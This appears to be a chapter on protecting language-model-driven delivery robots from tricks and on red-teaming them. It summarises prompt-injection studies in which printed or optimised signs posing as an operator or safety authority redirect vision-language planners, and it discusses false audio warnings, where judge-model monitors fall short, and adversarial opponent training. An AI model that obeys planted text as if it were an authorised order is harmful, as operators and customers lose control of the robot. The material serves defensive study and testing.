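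The attacker in this model knows exactly how the robot chooses its moves. The robot is also unusually easy to fool, because it picks each move from the latest reading and a little memory, with no allowance for false readings. Rahmani and colleagues tested no defence, and all their results are calculations on a grid. But because one reading accounts for most of the damage, a designer could run the same calculation on a real route to find the most critical reading, then add a second, independent source for it.

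### Text that a planner takes as an order

If a robot's planner is built on a language model, it may follow a written instruction in the camera's view as though the operator had sent it, because the model receives the task and the robot's observations in the same input. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker changes the task description, from an indirect form, in which the task stays the same and the attacker leaves text where the robot will read it. A planner with fixed rules may misread a sign, but it can't take new orders from one.

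In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested the indirect form on three vision-language models, which take both images and text. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, then asked each model which item a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. The 20 misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the outcome.

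Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The most effective notes were written as if they came from an operator, a control system or a safety authority, and they succeeded in up to 80% of trials with the first two models. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the text correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative, so a better camera wouldn't help. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o and Gemini followed the notes more often, partly because some notes could now replace the rule.

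Those notes were plain printed text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to optimise the wording and appearance of misleading signs. The signs' highest success rates in simulation were 95.5% against an aerial tracking system, 81.8% against a driving model and 72.8% against a drone-landing system. Against a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded more than 87% of the time. The driving model ignored one sign but followed another with the same word in different colours, so a robot that ignores one version of a sign may still follow another.

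None of this evidence measures the risk to a delivery robot on a sidewalk. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several attack studies from 2025 and 2026 that used only simulation, including one on navigation. *When Prompts Control Robots* describes its success rates as an upper bound because it gave the text directly to the model, without the errors a robot would make reading a real sign. All three models in the sorting study are also older than today's strongest models, which may respond differently.

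### A second model that checks the plan

As a defence, another model could inspect the plan before the robot acts. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already compromised the planner and that harmful actions may be scattered through an otherwise normal plan. The defence has access to the plan, an accurate description of the surroundings and a language model that the attacker doesn't control.

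PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan. The judge model then labels each action in turn as harmless or malicious, taking into account the actions before it. If the label is harmless, a second model call predicts how the action would change the surroundings, and the judge uses that prediction for the next step. If the label is malicious, the robot stops. This is meant to catch plans whose steps look harmless separately, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying that glass into a coffee maker.

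Altaweel and colleagues built their test from 750 harmless household plans and 91 harmful behaviours that they inserted into such plans. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge model | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
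|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | No figure | 78.7% | Higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | No figure | 53.2% | Higher |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | No figure | 50.7% | Higher |

PROTEA helped the three models that had missed the most. With the other three, it mainly added false alarms, because those models flagged wasteful or repeated steps as dangerous. It also needs up to 40 model calls for a plan of 20 steps, while the simpler method needs one.

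False alarms would be a bigger problem in a delivery fleet, where nearly all plans are harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of malicious plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 plans produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are correct.

The method is also poorly suited to handling planted text. A false notice can corrupt the description of the surroundings that the judge relies on. The judge is also meant to detect harm, and taking a parcel to the wrong door may look harmless. The models most often missed the loss of important items such as keys and phones, which is the category closest to a robot abandoning its cargo.

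### Orders only through authenticated channels

Deciding in advance who can give the robot orders is more reliable. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that is carrying medicine to one nurses' station when it passes a notice redirecting all packages to another. A check for collisions and speed would allow the new route because it is safe, even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

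In their system, the operator approves a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The operator then adds a digital signature, which nobody can produce without the operator's secret key. The planner can propose anything, but the robot carries out an action a only if it passes two separate checks:

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t, and S is 1 if the action is physically safe. Ordinary software checks whether an action is in Π_M(s, t), so no wording on a sign can create an exception.

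Chepuri and Srivastava tried to redirect two language models with planted instructions in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a forbidden action in about 19% of its trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 72%. The first check blocked all 109 forbidden actions. In a separate test, it blocked 11 attacks that a safety check alone had allowed, and it accepted all seven legitimate actions. The researchers call the results preliminary, and no robot moved in any of the trials.

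A perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the software only compares each proposal with a list. The system can still fail if the list is wrong. In an early run, it wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission didn't list a low battery as a condition for returning.

The next table applies the same principle to a delivery robot.

| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| Customer's account | The delivery point, within the service area |
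| Remote operator, logged in | The route, or whether the trip continues |
| Position and obstacle sensors | The robot's belief about where it is and what is nearby |
| Signs and other text on camera | The robot's belief about closures and hazards |
| Language-model planner | Nothing directly; it only proposes actions |

Confirming a genuine notice delays the delivery. Suppose nine notices in ten are genuine and each takes 3 minutes to confirm. The robot then spends 30 minutes confirming ten notices to avoid one wrong delivery. That delay is worthwhile for a change of address but excessive for a choice between two corridors, which the mission can leave to the planner.

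### Text in the scene as evidence

A robot can't ignore all text, because it needs street names, building numbers and warnings about closed sidewalks. It should treat this text as observations, like the bystander's statement about the closed door. A notice can raise the probability that an entrance is shut, and the planner can then choose another route to the same customer.

Samarakoon and colleagues compared three ways to stop a model from obeying text in an image: telling it to ignore such instructions, having it check its own plan in a separate call, and covering all text before it received the image. The table shows how often the model still obeyed the text.

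| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction adds almost no computation but works inconsistently, and the separate check adds another model call. Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but these covered only 540 combinations of note, command, layout and model, each run ten times under nearly identical conditions. The notes were also clearly printed and always in the same place. On a street, the software that finds text could miss handwriting that the model can still read.

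Covering text also removes information that a delivery robot needs. As a compromise, separate software can read the signs and pass only fixed categories to the planner, such as "sidewalk closed" or "building 12". The planner never receives the original wording, but it also loses any useful detail that fits no category.

The designer can also let text make the robot more cautious but never less cautious. A sign may make it slow down or avoid a path, but shouldn't make it cross against a signal. False warnings can still delay the robot, but they are unlikely to hurt anyone.

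### Checks against the map, the time and a second sensor

Many false scenes conflict with something the robot already knows. A restaurant that accepted an order five minutes ago is probably open, even if the sign on its door says otherwise. To use such conflicts, the planner has to allow for readings that somebody has altered. If τ is the probability of tampering and D describes the readings that a tamperer would produce, the observation model becomes:

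O_τ(o | s) = (1 − τ) O(o | s) + τ D(o | s)

For example, suppose the map and wheel sensors give a 98% probability that the robot is outside building A and a 2% probability that it is outside building B next door. The camera reads B's number on the wall, and it misreads a number this way only once in 1,000 readings. A planner that ignores tampering calculates a 95% probability that the robot is outside B. If the planner assumes that 5% of buildings in the area have had their number replaced with that of the building next door, the probability is only 28%.

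The robot then compares the building's shape with its map, using a laser scanner that identifies the right building 90% of the time. If the scanner indicates A, the probability of B falls to 4%. A second camera pointed at the building's number would add almost no information, but the scanner helps because changing the number doesn't change the building's shape.

Too much suspicion also causes errors. If only one building in 1,000 carries a false number, the probability of B after the camera reading is still 91%, and the robot should suspect its position estimate first. Each extra check takes time, and sensors often disagree even when nobody is tricking the robot, for instance because satellite positioning is less accurate between tall buildings.

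### Actions that no observation can authorise

For some actions, even strong evidence from the scene shouldn't be enough. The designer can put these on a fixed list that the planner can't edit:

- opening the cargo bin without the customer's code or app
- changing the delivery address
- leaving the service area
- switching off the emergency brake
- accepting new software

Separate software should enforce this list, and if that software crashes, the robot shouldn't carry out the planner's commands unchecked. For this reason, Chepuri and Srivastava make the check a mandatory step between the planner and the motors.

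The list will sometimes make the robot refuse a reasonable request. A police officer who wants to inspect the bin will have to wait for the remote operator, and if the network is down, the wait could be long. The list also can't prevent tricks that use only permitted actions. A false closure sign can still send the robot down an alley inside the service area. Limiting each mission to a few streets would reduce that risk but leave the robot fewer ways around real construction.

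### A fallback that others can trigger

When the evidence remains unclear, the robot can slow down or stop, but opponents can exploit this too. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short false safety warnings to a simulated household robot's audio transcript, imitating a hidden loudspeaker. With the five most effective phrases and no defence, four language models stopped the robot in an average of 68% of trials.

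Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced this to 12%, but each then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. Under this instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. It also often stalled when there was no false warning. Two different warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning repeated, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence, even though both could come from the same loudspeaker.

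The robot should therefore still stop for a warning, but the designer should limit how long each stop lasts. Thirty false warnings delay the robot by 5 minutes if it looks around with its own sensors for 10 seconds each time before continuing, but by an hour if it waits 2 minutes each time for an operator. If the robot gets several warnings in one place and finds no evidence to support them, it can leave by another route, while still stopping briefly for any new warning.

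When a sign is doubtful, slowing down is often enough. Halving the robot's speed from 5 miles per hour adds about 45 seconds over 100 metres. If a strange sign appears while the robot is on a crosswalk and the way ahead is clear, it should finish crossing before stopping. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe place and asking for help, each under narrow conditions.

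### Whether a trick counts as hacking

Using the malicious program that altered the cost map in Szvoren and colleagues' experiments would be hacking in the ordinary sense, because the attacker has to get into the robot's software. It is less clear how the law treats someone who causes the same delay with a cardboard box or a printed notice. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) argues that anti-hacking laws fit such tricks badly, because a broad reading could punish harmless behaviour and a narrow one could miss dangerous attacks.

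The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Someone who tapes a notice to a wall doesn't log in to anything. But the statute also covers knowingly transmitting information or a command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization, and it defines damage to include making a system less available. A prosecutor could argue that this covers posting a sign designed to disable a robot.

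In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they misuse access they already have. This narrower reading makes it harder to treat a planted sign as unlawful access, but the case didn't concern robots or the statute's rule on damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may reach further, because it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation.

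Designers should treat it as unsettled whether tricking a robot with a planted notice or object counts as hacking. Taking the food is theft either way, and other laws may cover damage or obstruction. In any of these cases, the company would have to show that somebody placed the notice or object there on purpose, so it should keep a record of the item and of the robot's response.

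## Testing whether the robot can be tricked

A planner with all of these defences can still fail against a trick that its designers didn't think of, so other people should try hard to defeat the robot before it goes into service. Testing should start in simulation, where a thousand attempts cost very little. Simulated people are never quite like real ones, so the next step is to pay people to try to trick the real robot. The last step is a short trial on supervised streets. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites Burton's argument that a single form of evidence isn't enough to ensure that a machine-learning system is safe.

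The tester should freeze the software and set the pass limits before the first attempt. If the designers repair the robot after every failure, no single version goes through the whole test.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful tricks divided by attempts, with a definition of success for each trick |
| Time lost | Trip time with an opponent minus trip time without one, on average and at worst |
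| Exploitability | The policy's result against its best-informed opponent minus the best achievable guarantee |
| False suspicion | The share of harmless people whom the robot avoids, warns or reports as opponents |
| Operator calls | Calls per 100 trips, and the minutes that operators spend on them |

In the two-route example, the best guarantee was 20 minutes. Always taking the short route was exploitable by 10 minutes, and always taking the long route by 5.

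The tester needs all five measures because a robot can do well on one by doing badly on another. A robot that calls an operator whenever somebody stops in front of it may be very hard to trick. But if one harmless person stops on each trip, as in the earlier example, 2,000 robots making ten trips a day would produce 20,000 calls a day. Some failures, such as pushing a person or opening the bin without the customer's code or app, should rule the robot out however good its averages are.

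### Scripted pranks

Researchers often test robot navigation in simulated crowds where nobody works against the robot. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated pedestrians yield, slow down and avoid collisions. The 20 simulated people in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) avoid one another but ignore the robot. The robot therefore can't rely on them to make way, but they also never follow it or block it on purpose.

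*Stranger Danger!* (2024) uses a harder crowd, whose members move more and more erratically over 500 trials. All but one of the navigation policies did much worse as the movement became more random. However, these people are not trying to trick the robot. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) adds that simple pedestrian models leave out much of how people vary and adapt, which limits what a simulated test can show.

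The tester has to write pranks into the simulation. The simplest is a person who stands in front of the robot and stays there. Even this can defeat a modern system. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a sidewalk policy that stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian remained nearby, and didn't try anything else. In a narrow passage, it stopped repeatedly until somebody intervened. The tester can also script tricks from earlier sections, such as a blocker who steps aside just before the robot's time limit, a false report of a closed door, or a box in the narrowest passage.

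Testers can use research on driverless cars to choose the conditions in which to test each prank. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) sorts the things that can make a car fail into 15 classes. These include light, weather, road surface, animals and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, some of whom may obstruct the car on purpose. More than one element may have contributed to 101 of the 116 Californian collisions used to check the list, so pranks need testing in bad conditions as well as good ones. Even four kinds of trick, three levels of light, three kinds of weather and three crowd sizes produce 108 combinations to test.

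Two of the collisions fitted no class, because in both someone opened the door of a parked vehicle into the car's path. Any list of cases will have gaps like this. Saffary and colleagues also leave to future work how likely each event is and how much control an attacker has, so a delivery company has to weight the cases using its own logs.

Software can generate cases too. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, produce plans for an agent that hides its interest in a "risky" goal, meaning one that an observer would fear. They first calculate how close the agent can get before that goal becomes the most likely explanation of its movements:

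R = min over g' of [ d(g, g') + d(start, g) − d(start, g') ] / 2

Here g is the risky goal, g' is any other goal and d is the length of the shortest path. Suppose the robot must pass through a narrow gate. A prankster starts 30 metres from both the gate and a bus stop, which are 20 metres apart. R is then (20 + 30 − 30) / 2 = 10 metres.

A loitering prankster walks to about 10 metres from the gate and wanders there. An obfuscating one moves so that the gate and the bus stop remain about equally likely destinations. A deceptive one goes halfway to the gate, turns off towards a random spot, and repeats this until he is within 10 metres. Masters and colleagues call this the shoe-tying algorithm, after the film detective who ties a shoelace as an excuse to stop. One person in the TikTok videos of delivery robots used the same excuse.

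Thirty people watched clips of agents following such plans in a simulated warehouse, hospital and delivery network. They flagged between 85% and 88% of the loitering, obfuscating and deceptive agents as suspicious, but took longest to flag the deceptive ones. They also flagged 23% of the agents that went straight to a harmless goal, and stopped 12.6% of them. Participants had reason to be wary, because they knew that some agents might be malicious and four of the five behaviours involved a dangerous goal. The robot has to do far better on a sidewalk, where almost everybody is harmless. If it passes 50 people per trip and wrongly suspects 1% of them, it will wrong somebody about once every two trips.

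These plans don't respond to what the robot does. They are useful for checking whether the robot misjudges people, but we need a different kind of test to see how it handles opponents who look for its weaknesses.

### Opponents that learn

Reinforcement learning can find tricks that no script writer has imagined. If the robot's policy π stays fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary planning problem in which the robot is just another part of the surroundings:

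T_π(s' | s, h) = Σ π(a | s) T(s' | s, a, h)

The opponent's action is h, the sum runs over the robot's possible actions a, and s includes the robot's belief. The opponent receives a reward whenever the robot fails. It only needs to observe how the robot acts and doesn't need the robot's code.

Training an opponent against a robot can uncover strange tricks. In one game from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a simulated humanoid robot has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped this runner 47% of the time, while a blocker trained specifically against the runner stopped it 86% of the time. The trained blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

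When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker therefore tricked the runner through what it observed rather than by force. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so testing only against erratic opponents would not have revealed the weakness.

More recent work applies the same idea to traffic. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains opponents that make rule-based driving agents fail. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), two learned opponents work together to block a car's path, which a test with only one opponent would miss. A planner trained against such opponents reacted earlier and avoided some of the failures.

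Some attacks, such as jumping out one step ahead of a moving robot, would defeat any planner. The tester should count these separately from failures the robot could have avoided. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) makes this distinction for two learned driving planners. In scenes where the car ahead braked and failure was avoidable, one planner failed 58% of the time, compared with 9% in the original scenes without the attack. The other failed 15% of the time, compared with 2%.

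Physical robots have similar weaknesses. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that sequences of small, well-chosen disturbances could make even advanced controllers for four-legged robots fail. In *RedVLA* (2026), robot arms completed more than 90% of ordinary tasks. When researchers placed a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and eight failures in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, but the gap between ordinary and attacked results is too large to be chance.

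None of this work trained opponents against a delivery robot. A company that does so will have to limit what the opponents can do. Otherwise, an opponent rewarded for every minute of delay will probably learn to stand in front of the robot and never move, which is a trick the tester already knows. If the opponent can block the robot for only 60 seconds per trip, it has to look for other tricks. *Keep on Going* (2025) limits its attacker in a similar way, and a humanoid robot trained against that attacker became steadier.

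The limits shouldn't rule out behaviour that breaks the planner's own assumptions, though. The planner in The Deception Game failed far more often once the simulated human could break its central hypothesis, and a test that ruled out such behaviour would have missed those failures.

### Why surviving one opponent proves little

Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, which cut that blocker's success rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner. One version of the improved runner could also no longer deal with a normal blocker. The tester therefore needs to train new opponents and repeat the ordinary trips after each repair.

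The same thing happened in the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a leading program whose developer had trained it to resist a known trick. The program that had originally used the trick against KataGo no longer won any games. After Tseng and colleagues trained that program against the improved KataGo, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the trick.

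They also alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 81% of games. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, although the attacker did worse when the defender had more time to search for moves.

People can copy a trick that they could never have found themselves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a Go expert on the research team learned an attack that a computer had found, then used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help. A teenager might copy a trick against a delivery robot in the same way, even though a sidewalk is less predictable than a Go board and the teenager can't practise against the robot a million times.

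A trained opponent can therefore show that a robot is easy to exploit, but never that it is hard to exploit. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that finding the true worst opponent in a large game would mean going through every possible sequence of moves. They train an opponent and use its result instead, which gives a lower bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) tightens the bound by training three opponents with different methods and keeping the strongest:

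estimated exploitability = max over k of C(π, σ_k) − V

C is the average cost of policy π against trained opponent σ_k, and V is the best achievable guarantee. Suppose a robot always takes the long route. Its trips average 15 minutes against an opponent that has learned to wait on the short route, 20 minutes against one that tosses a coin, and 25 minutes against one that has learned to wait on the long route. The last opponent is the strongest, so it gives the correct value of C − V, which is 5 minutes.

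If the tester had trained only the opponent on the short route, the robot would have appeared to beat the 20-minute guarantee. No policy can do that against its worst opponent, so the result would show that the training had failed. On a real map V is usually unknown, so the tester can instead report how much longer the trip takes than an unopposed one.

### Inviting people to trick the robot

Published trials in which people try to defeat a robot seem to be rare, and there may be none with a delivery robot. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), five people tried to snatch objects from a robot's grip so that it would learn to hold them more firmly. At least one of them stopped using pulls that the robot had trouble resisting and began to help it.

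A reward for each successful trick gives people a reason to keep trying, but it can also make them reckless, as chocolates did in Camara and colleagues' board game. Withholding the chocolates after a collision didn't prevent this, so the trial also needs a closed area, a low top speed, consent from everyone present and a staff member who can stop the robot. Attempts that end in an emergency stop belong in a separate category, because three volunteers in Soni and Fox's experiment deliberately kept going to test the emergency stop.

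Participants' knowledge matters as much as their earnings. Half of them could receive a plain description of the robot's policy and videos of the trained opponents' best tricks. Comparing the two halves' results would show how much the robot depends on secrecy and whether people can carry out the tricks that the software opponents found.

The trial also needs people who are not trying to trick the robot. Some should walk past, take a photograph or wait for a friend, and some should use wheelchairs or mobility scooters. Neither the remote operators nor the people scoring the recordings should know who is trying to trick the robot. Otherwise they may judge the same behaviour differently depending on who does it.

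Each participant should make several attempts, because people improve. These invented results are for 40 people who each try five times:

| Attempt | Successful tricks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| 5 | 11 of 40 | 27.5% |

The overall rate of 14.5% fits few people, because the rate rises with repeated attempts. A stranger who meets the robot once is more like somebody on a first attempt, while a neighbour who sees it every evening is more like somebody on a fifth. The rate is still rising when the trial ends.

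### How many attempts are enough

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. Its upper 95% limit is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

After 300 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. The limit is much higher when there are fewer trials. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that a real robot avoided collisions in all ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. By the same formula, the collision rate in such crossings could be as high as 26%.

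Comparing two versions of the robot takes more attempts. If the versions have success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed for each is about:

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 attempts per version, while distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430. A trial with paid participants can therefore detect large improvements, but detecting small ones usually requires simulation.

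Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. If 30 people make ten attempts each, the 300 attempts provide less information than 300 independent ones, because somebody who fails once will probably fail again in the same way. In the extreme case where each person's attempts all have the same outcome, the trial contains only 30 independent results, and the upper limit after no successes is 9.5%. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking each person for more attempts.

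A field trial is a slow way to measure resistance to tricks. If people interfere with 2% of trips, the robots must make 15,000 trips to encounter 300 cases of interference. The Osaka field test was based on only eight cases of abuse. False suspicion is much faster to measure, because if one harmless person stops in front of the robot on each trip, 300 trips provide 300 chances to check for it. The supervised trial should therefore concentrate on false suspicion, ordinary delays and operator calls, and leave most of the deliberate tricks to the paid participants.

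### When opponents adapt

The sample sizes are also valid only if people keep trying the same tricks with the same skill. A tester who ran 2,300 games with the old attacking program against each version of KataGo would have found a very large improvement, but it disappeared once the attacker had practised. For a fair comparison, opponents need time to practise against each new version before the tester starts counting.

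The tester can also report how many hours they spent with the robot before they could trick it. Tseng and colleagues similarly treat the computing power needed to train a successful attacker as one measure of robustness. A trick that takes a hundred hours to find is less worrying than one that takes five minutes, but only until someone posts it online and others can use it without finding it themselves.

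Suppose 1% of attempts to trick the robot succeed in the trial. After the release, somebody films a trick that works 80% of the time, and one attempt in ten copies it. The success rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%, although the robot hasn't changed. If none of the participants had found the trick, no number of attempts before the release could have ruled this out.

The company therefore has to keep recording how each trick worked, where it happened and what it cost. It doesn't need to identify the person responsible to do this. A sudden increase in one place is often the first sign of a new trick. For example, suppose one neighbourhood normally averages two long blockages a week. If these happen independently, seven or more in a week will occur by chance about once in 220 weeks. If a popular prank raises the average to eight, an alarm set at seven will detect it in the first week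 69% of the time. A company watching 50 such neighbourhoods would get about one false alarm a month, which its staff could easily check.

Some successful tricks leave no such sign. A robot that acts on a false notice takes a longer route, and its log looks normal. Staff can look for these cases by checking whether the obstacles in a random sample of detours were real. They can also search for new videos of pranks and pay members of the public who report a weakness.

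When the company changes the software in response to test results, those results no longer apply to the new version. The company should rerun every known trick, train new opponents, repeat the tests with people who aren't trying to trick the robot, and install the update on a few robots before the whole fleet.

Adding each new trick to the training data may not be enough. KataGo's developer did this as online players and researchers found new attacks, yet Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won 56% of its games against the updated program. If variations of one trick keep working on a delivery robot, a firm limit is probably better than more training. For instance, a cap on the time the robot can lose on one stretch of sidewalk applies to every way of blocking it, including those nobody has tried yet.
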